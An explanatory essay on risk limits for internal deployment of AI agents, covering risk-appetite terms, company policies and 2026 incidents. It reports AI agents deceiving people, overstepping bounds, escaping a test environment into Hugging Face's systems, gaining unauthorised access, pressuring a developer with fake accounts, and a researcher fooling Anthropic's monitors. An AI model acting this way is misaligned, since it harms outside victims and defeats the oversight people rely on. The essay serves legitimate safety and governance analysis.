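# Separate risk limits for internal and public use of capable AI agents

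## What is risk appetite, and what is internal deployment?

Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk that an organisation decides in advance to accept in pursuit of its aims. The idea is most developed in banking, where the board of directors approves a written statement of risk appetite and managers turn it into limits for each part of the bank. Internal deployment, a term from AI governance, means the use of an AI model by its own developer's staff and systems, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. Risk appetite is relevant to internal deployment because AI companies use their most capable models internally first, increasingly for the research that produces the next models.

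Suppose a company has just trained a new AI agent. It will not sell the agent yet because the safeguards for the public product are unfinished, but its researchers want to use the agent to run experiments tomorrow. Someone, perhaps the head of research, the chief executive or the board, has to decide how much risk that work may carry, and needs a unit for measuring that risk.

In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decided to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build that model's successors, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait slows the process by which models improve their successors and leaves time to look for faults. But nobody can work out from its length how likely an accident is on day 15, or what likelihood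 Anthropic would have refused to accept.

### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

Banks and their supervisors were using the same terms for risk in different senses, so the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on the stability of the financial system, set out common definitions in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The example of a couple with some savings can illustrate how the terms differ.

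The couple have $60,000 and need $20,000 of it for rent and debts this year. Their *risk capacity* is $40,000, because losing more would make them default. Similarly, a bank's risk capacity is the most risk it can take on before it breaks its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others.

*Risk appetite* is how much of that capacity the couple choose to risk for some gain. They decide to accept a loss of up to $15,000 in a bad year. They can't calculate this figure, and a more nervous couple with the same savings could choose $2,000 and be just as rational.

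They want to buy shares and to lend money to a friend's café, so they assign $10,000 of their risk appetite to the shares and $5,000 to the café. For the shares they adopt a *risk tolerance*, a stated level of one risk that they must not exceed. Theirs is a one-in-twenty chance, in any year, of losing over $10,000. If share prices fall by more than 40% in about one year out of twenty, the couple stay within the tolerance by holding no more than $25,000 of shares. That ceiling is a *risk limit*, which is useful because they can check it on a phone.

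The *risk profile* is the risk they are running today. Suppose share prices have risen, so the couple now hold $30,000 of shares, and the café has borrowed $4,000. A 40% fall in share prices would cost them $12,000, and if the café failed in the same year, they would lose $16,000 in total. They are over their share limit and $1,000 over their appetite. This is a *breach*, an event in which a measured value passes its limit. A breach should trigger a response fixed beforehand, here the sale of $5,000 of shares. The couple are richer than before, and the possible loss is still far below their capacity. The limit is useful because it prompts them to act before they lose money.

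The Board notes that authors use "appetite", "tolerance" and "limit" with slightly different meanings, and it keeps only "appetite" and "limit". For AI, "tolerance" is a useful third term, because the link between what a developer can measure, such as a test score or a count of incidents, and the chance of a disaster is much weaker than the link between a share price and a loss.

The Board says that a bank's directors should approve the appetite statement, which the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer develop with them. Those three officers then translate it into constraints for each business line. Supervisors should check the minutes for signs that the directors did more than rubber-stamp a proposal. The Board also wants quantitative measures that a bank can add up across its parts and divide again, which is not possible with days of waiting.

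Unlike an AI developer, the couple are risking their own money. If an agent causes a catastrophe, people outside the company bear most of the loss, so the developer's capital is a poor measure of how much risk it should take.

### What agents do in AI research

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by using tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and chooses what to do next, often for hours and without a person approving each step.

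Such a system has many possible uses in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents spent much of that effort on code, technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

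Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some concrete examples. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Researchers also have to build the tests that judge new models and new code, and agents help with the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase, most of which Claude wrote.

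AI agents' ability varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs. In the same report, they failed at three quarters of the complex jobs on inference code, the software that runs finished models.

Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Here, "leads" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work. The share was below 1% in February 2026. By August, about 30,000 agents were working there at the same time, though none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Those details come from a Chinese news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*.

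### Where internal deployment begins and ends

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", a definition that later writers adapt. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) adds that the exclusivity may be temporary or permanent, and that the system may be used for legal or personnel work as well as research. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 inside the company for about six months before launch. Internal deployment can also start before a model is finished. Anthropic let its staff use several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stage of training.

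A model that only staff can use is a clear case of internal deployment. A version without safety filters is nearly as clear a case, because customers don't have access to it, even if they can use a filtered version of the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how AI companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and development. Anthropic, for instance, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology.

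Released models with extra permissions are harder to classify. Inside the company, an agent may read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's copy can do on the developer's systems. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) count such cases as internal use in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The older definition can be read to cover them too, despite the word "exclusively" and the fact that anyone can buy the model, because Stix and colleagues define an AI system to include the prompts and databases around the trained model. On that reading, a released model connected to the training cluster is a system that only the developer has.

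Definitions of internal deployment, several of which Pistillo collects, differ on whether it includes use by outside partners. Meta counts only models that are exclusively available to its own personnel, while a 2025 paper by Acharya and Delaney allows for a few external experts. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Stix and colleagues, classes deployment to private customers as external. The difference matters for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced access for a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan for general release. It seems better to treat the partners' use as external deployment, because their agents work on the partners' own systems, under people whom Anthropic does not employ and cannot supervise in the same way.

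A developer can keep using a model internally after partners or customers have it, so the same model can be in internal and external deployment at once. A separate limit on internal use therefore has to apply to the use, with its particular permissions and safeguards, because a limit that covered only unreleased models would miss much internal use.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk, in likelihood and severity, above which an organisation does not accept an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper treats "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold, though the terms are used differently. An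 organisation states a tolerance for a risk in general and applies a threshold to decide whether to go ahead in a particular case.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In 2025 Anthropic had one for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. This description specifies neither a harm nor a probability. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy also defined its levels by capability, but called them "risk thresholds."

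A model can pass a capability threshold while staying well below a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because risk depends on ability and on other factors, such as what the agent can reach, who is watching it and whether it has any tendency to misbehave.

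Companies mostly decide by capability thresholds. This is reasonable because testers can measure what a model can do, whereas estimates of rare disasters draw on few past incidents and rest largely on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

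That arrangement has a weakness when models are used internally. If a company lets a model it has already tested start training runs unsupervised, the risk rises even though the model's capability scores haven't changed.

### What a quantified tolerance has to contain

A numerical risk tolerance needs a defined harm, a probability, a period and the activity it covers. If any of these is missing, the number is ambiguous. The aviation figure includes all four because it sets a one-in-a-billion chance, per hour of flying, that an aircraft loses the ability to fly and land safely.

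How much a risk limit covers depends on how the harm is defined. American regulators of rocket launches once had three thresholds of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single threshold of one in 10,000 for all three together, which left the overall level about the same. A developer that accepted a one in 10,000 risk of model theft would be making a very different promise from one that accepted the same risk for all catastrophes combined. Koessler and colleagues also want a rule on causation, starting from whether the harm would have happened without the model.

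Without a probability, a company can only describe a risk in words. METR and Anthropic can agree that a risk is "low", but a reader cannot tell whether five low risks add up to a moderate one, or whether a risk rated "low" next year will be twice as large as one rated "low" this year.

How strict a risk tolerance is depends on the period it covers. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. If the same chance applied each day, the risk over a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^365, or about 3.6%. AI complicates the choice of period because harm can be delayed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. Similarly, an agent could corrupt the training of the next model this year, and the damage could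 come to light much later. Whoever sets the tolerance has to specify whether it is the act or the harm that must fall within the period.

The activity sets the amount of exposure. If aviation's one-in-a-billion figure applied to each agent-hour, and the 30,000 agents at Anthropic ran around the clock for a year, there would be about 263 million agent-hours and an expected 0.26 failures, or a 23% chance of at least one if failures are independent. This calculation doesn't estimate the real risk, but it shows how a figure that sounds negligible for one agent can be alarming for a company.

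The activity a limit covers also has to be broad enough that work cannot shift outside it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the research workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. A higher allocation to other models made up about 85% of the drop. If the other models were safer, the restriction did what OpenAI wanted. But under a tolerance that covered only Astra, OpenAI would have recorded a large fall in activity when the total hardly changed.

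## How do the risks of internal use differ from those of a public product?

A separate limit for internal use is worth having only if that use carries different risks from a public product. An internal agent is usually more capable, works under fewer safeguards and has access to more sensitive systems. But a public model has far more users, and its developer knows little about most of them. Which use is riskier depends on the type of harm. Strangers seeking help with a weapon are mostly a risk with public products, while an agent tampering with its developer's research is mostly a risk with internal use.

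### Agents and insiders

In a guide for companies on reporting the risks of internal use, Delaney and colleagues trace those risks to agents that misbehave and insiders who misuse them. An agent might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, sabotage the training of its successor, or copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to a computer outside the company. Insiders, meaning employees or contractors with privileged access, might steal a model or secretly alter it, perhaps for a foreign government. Capable models make insiders more dangerous because the models are powerful tools and worth stealing.

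Harm from an agent or an insider takes means, motive and opportunity. Suppose an agent edits the code that trains the next model. It has the means for sabotage if it can write a hidden flaw that reviewers would miss. It has a motive if training has left it with a goal that the flaw would serve, and it has the opportunity if nobody checks its edits. A developer can prevent the sabotage by removing any one of these. Opportunity is probably the easiest to remove, because the developer sets the agent's permissions. Delaney and colleagues suggest evidence that a company could report on each factor:

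| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting on its own | Scores on tests of capability and AI research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour in staged temptations; records of cheating and other misbehaviour | Permissions; monitoring; results of security tests |
| Insider | How much more the internal model helps than a public one; resistance to attempts to get round its safeguards | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Number of people at each level of access; logging; defences against manipulation of staff |

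They leave out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from an agent that attempts a task beyond its ability. A limit on internal use would probably have to count those too, since a broken safety test does the same damage whether or not anyone meant to break it.

The same factors apply to a public product, with customers in place of insiders. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper describe three ways internal use differs. The developer gives the system fewer restrictions and more permissions. Internal users have deeper access, so an employee may be able to rewrite an agent's standing instructions or connect it to other agents. The applications also have higher stakes, because they can involve private data, business strategy or the design of the next model.

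### Capability, safeguards and access

Internal use carries more risk from capability because a company's staff get the strongest models first, and the company may not release them. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it calls Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plan to release it. The available measurements compare it with Claude Mythos 5, which only a restricted group of outsiders can use. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public model, Fable 5, but different safeguards, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

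How large the gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 looks depends on the test. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress. In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model looks for the causes of problems that came up in the company's own work and that the company has since solved. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so Model 2 had about a quarter fewer failures. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

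Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic may have built the model for internal tasks and neglected a range of other skills. If so, a developer that used a general index to judge internal risk would underestimate the risk in AI research, where agents do some of their most sensitive work. The gap may also grow. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too.

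Safeguards against misuse are weaker inside the company, partly by choice. Kwon and Casper explain that the developer accepts some extra risk in return for better performance because it controls the environment and employs the users. Safeguards can also be missing by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which lasted eleven months. Anthropic has since started to build controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

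Internal agents get some checks too. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally, and at first let staff use it only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but he notes that the review was brief and mostly discussions, and that most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, if that use is the biggest danger.

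Internal use also carries more risk from access to sensitive systems. Research agents work with private code and training runs, and some internal agents work close to the model weights and security controls. A customer's agent should be able to reach only what the customer connects it to, but some customers may be governments or other AI developers. Anthropic lists undermining decisions in major governments and research at other AI companies among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

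Wide access also makes an internal system hard to check. It may call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs that alter how later systems behave. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check, such as an input filter or a periodic audit, can capture the combined risk of these actions.

### Users, scrutiny and detection

A public product is riskier in that it has more users, who are less trustworthy on average. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in a million wants help with a biological weapon. A product with 100 million users would then have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 staff would have 0.5 on average, even if an employee were a hundred times as likely as a customer to want that help. But an insider may face no filters and could do more harm than any one customer. When agents misbehave on their own initiative, the risk depends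 less on the number of people using them than on the number of agents and the work they are doing.

Internal use gets much less outside scrutiny than a public product. Once a model is on sale, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. Internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. AI developers have some recent legal duties to report, but otherwise they choose what outsiders learn.

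Even a member of Congress can find it hard to get answers from an AI company. Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic in August 2026 about a series of security incidents. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including how one of its models had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave researchers at one outside evaluator, METR, employee-level access to its internal systems. But the public doesn't necessarily learn what an evaluator sees. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions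 and disclose that the redactions mattered.

It is harder to say whether developers would detect harm sooner in internal or public use. A developer can log almost everything its internal agents do, including their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that the risk is low. It says that an agent would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would probably catch at least one of them, and that staff could then step in.

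One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding setups. Suppose this monitor worked alone and recognised four out of five of the bad actions it read. It would have a 20% chance of catching a single attempt and an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten, provided the attempts were independent. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. An agent that acted only in those gaps could go undetected however often it tried.

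Mowshowitz is sceptical because Anthropic failed to notice that its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The company discovered this only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not find one incident from January 2026 until August. For the moment, internal use seems to carry more risk of late detection because, although the developer has good records of it, few outsiders would notice a problem that the developer had missed.

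Internal use is generally easier to stop than public use, but its worst effects may still be impossible to undo. A developer can switch off an internal agent without disrupting anybody else's business. It can also withdraw a public model that runs on its own servers, with more disruption, but it can never recall weights it has published for download. If an agent or an insider gets an internal model's weights out of the company, the developer permanently loses control of that copy, and whoever holds it can strip out the safety training. Theft by outsiders is less of a reason to treat the two uses differently, because Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

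### How a flaw can pass into later models

An AI research agent can do harm through the future models it helps build. Anthropic's staff have used the company's Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and its researchers use Model 2 to write software and produce training data, as SiliconANGLE reports.

A fault in an agent's internal work can become a fault in a public product. For example, an agent that often reports success on tasks it has failed might write 100,000 training examples for the next model, some of which show the same habit. Another copy of the agent might write the test for dishonesty and make it too easy. The next model could then learn the habit, pass the test, go on sale and begin writing examples for its own successor. By then, the company may have retired the agent that caused the fault.

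Nobody in this example intends harm. Delaney and colleagues focus on deliberate cases, in which an agent or an insider poisons training data, corrupts the training code or tampers with the AI models that grade new ones. They warn that the effects could compound over time and be hard to detect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers eight pathways to catastrophe, two of which involve future models. In one, an agent hides flaws in code to help a future misaligned model, and in the other, it poisons the future model's training data.

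Mowshowitz considers this focus on intentional harm too narrow. He argues that the failures at OpenAI before the hack of the company Hugging Face, the summer's best-known security incident, mostly caused incidental harm, including some corruption of OpenAI's own training process.

Checks between one model and the next can stop a flaw, as long as they don't all miss the same things. If three independent checks each miss one flaw in five, fewer than one in a hundred gets past all three. If copies of a single model do all three checks and miss the same flaws, one in five gets through. This is a practical concern at Anthropic, where Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

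Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because how a company uses its agents today determines which products it can sell later, and when. A limit on internal use therefore has to count harm that may occur only after the company releases a later model. Otherwise the company would attribute that harm to the product and conclude that its internal use had been safe.

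### Anthropic's ranking of internal and external harm

Anthropic has compared internal and public use for one type of harm, catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which act in ways a well-informed, reasonable person would clearly object to. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that such harm is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's reasons are that external use is likely to be smaller in volume and more conservative. The analysis covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and part of the ranking follows from that choice, because Model 2 has no outside users. The ranking might not hold for a model with millions of customers.

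The ranking also covers only part of the risk. Anthropic breaks risk down into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. It considers mitigation of catastrophic harm "likely" for internal use but only "somewhat likely" for external use.

These judgements have opposite implications for which kind of use causes more harm. If internal use produced four times as many dangerous acts as external use, and Anthropic stopped 90% of the internal ones but only 60% of the external ones, the two would cause equal harm. The words "likely" and "somewhat likely" are too vague to show whether the real figures are near that balance. Still, the ranking is a useful admission, because Anthropic could have presented its internal work as the safer half of its business.

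In October, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described METR as questioning the risk report's methodology. Reviewers who have only a company's own document can check whether its argument is coherent, but they can't confirm the facts behind it, such as how much internal use the monitors cover.

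### What METR found inside four companies

METR had much more information for an earlier study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence. The study assessed whole companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026, so it could cover a model that was not close to release.

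METR assessed whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without human knowledge or permission. The agents had impressive technical skills. On tasks where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program, they finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an adversary would do.

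The evidence on motive was less reassuring. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR writes that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the work, or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The misbehaviour it saw was aimed at completing a task, in so far as it had any aim, and an agent with that aim would have little reason to keep a rogue deployment going once the task was over.

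To examine what opportunity a rogue agent would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one and attacking the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read a real agent's reasoning, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. This protection depends on models having to reason in words to solve hard problems, and METR found that the most advanced models still have to.

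METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, so its conclusion is a poor guide to the agents companies use now.

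The companies had some influence over the study. Each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality, but not which company supervised its agents worst.

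### Tests that reached other organisations

In July 2026, four months after METR's study period, OpenAI disclosed that several models had escaped from an isolated test environment and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators made some of their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

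The incident surprised OpenAI's officials. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own security tests. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, each at a different organisation. After the January case emerged, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

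The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5, although it had deliberately given the model internet access. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute said no harm resulted. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested.

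Neither Hugging Face nor the software developer used the models in these tests. "Internal" describes who uses a model, but its use can still harm outsiders. Government staff ran the institute's test, so it was not strictly internal deployment, but it lacked the same safeguards and public scrutiny. A developer that counted only damage to its own systems against an internal limit would leave out the harm to all of these victims.

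Anthropic attributes the incidents with its models to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security could have kept the models in the misconfigured tests off the internet, but they would still have had both faults when staff used them for ordinary research. After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

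## What limits on internal use exist today, in company policy and in law?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a published policy that restricts some internal use of their models, and California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use. Most of these rules require the company to do something once it has a specified kind of model. They differ in whether the company must act before its staff start using the model. None sets a maximum probability of harm.

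### What brings internal use under a company's policy

Google limits internal use only for some kinds of risk. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, but Google's staff can use it without those safeguards. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough, for now, to keep its employees from misusing such a model. It must still protect the model's weights from theft.

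The rules are stricter for models that might escape human control or automate AI research, because use inside the company could itself cause the harm. A Google governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment" of such a model. This applies to any model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. It also applies if use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or if a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. For models that meet either of these two research criteria, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the deployment is safe enough.

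Google exempts "further development" from this rule, so it may keep training a model it has judged too risky to deploy internally, provided the weights are secure. The distinction between deployment and development is hard to apply to research agents. When an agent writes training code for its successor, Google is both deploying the agent and developing the successor.

The timing of the tests is another weakness. Google schedules its full assessment of a new model's capabilities before the first external deployment, so staff could use the model for months before the assessment that would trigger the rule. Google could find out sooner, because it sets alert levels that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it can judge the research abilities by how much its own work has sped up.

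OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate requirements for releasing a model and for developing it, based on the model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI reasons that High abilities make existing dangers significantly worse, while Critical abilities could create unprecedented ones.

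A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally at large scale. OpenAI worries that an agent with these skills, if it could also work alone for long periods, might break out of its isolated environments and evade the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. The rule's wording is hard to interpret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an AI forum, includes the word "probably" in its summary of this rule, but not for any other safeguard in its list of the cybersecurity rules.

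A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That is roughly what research agents are for, but the requirement OpenAI attaches to this level is security against theft. In discussing abilities it is still studying, OpenAI also lists a "potential response", which is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above in any area. It sets no firmer condition on research use until the Critical level. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

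Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has analysed in public. This rule covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research. Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, must cover these models and any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic deployed a model between two reports, the later report must explain the decision and consider whether it still looks reasonable.

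These duties require Anthropic to explain risks, mostly after internal use has begun. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 March, Anthropic concludes on 21 March that the risks are significantly higher, and it publishes its analysis on 20 April. Anthropic has met the deadline, but its agents have already been running for 50 days. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, does approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not require Anthropic to finish the analysis before using the model.

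A comparison with earlier models also does not limit the total risk. Each published analysis becomes the new baseline, so the risk could rise by any amount over several years even if Anthropic met every deadline. Readers would at least know about the risk, because the company has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

Anthropic's policy recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. Once AI systems can sabotage their developer's work, the developer should make a strong argument that they won't do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Once they can automate research, even an insider with the highest level of access should get no significant help from them towards causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, and that these would have to take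 account of internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. It expects to meet the standard on sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It will still delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

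| Policy | Trigger for internal use | What the company must then do | How it describes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models it has already analysed in public | Publish an analysis within 30 days and cover the model in a risk report | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
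| OpenAI, version 2 | High in cybersecurity, for large-scale internal use; Critical in any area, for development | Have safeguards in place; at Critical, halt development until it has specified them | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google, version 3.1 | Stealth or AI research abilities, for high-risk internal deployment | Find the remaining risk acceptable beforehand, with a safety case for research abilities | "Significant" or "severe" harm |

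### OpenAI's Critical level in practice

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in August 2026. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

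The 2025 policy was blunter. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, though OpenAI expected to update the policy before any of its models reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the update as still to come. By then OpenAI had drawn up new security requirements and was letting work resume project by project. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused, and staff could no longer do some things with Astra that they had been able to do in July. This could be the promised halt, ended early for projects with adequate safeguards, or a milder response that OpenAI devised at the time.

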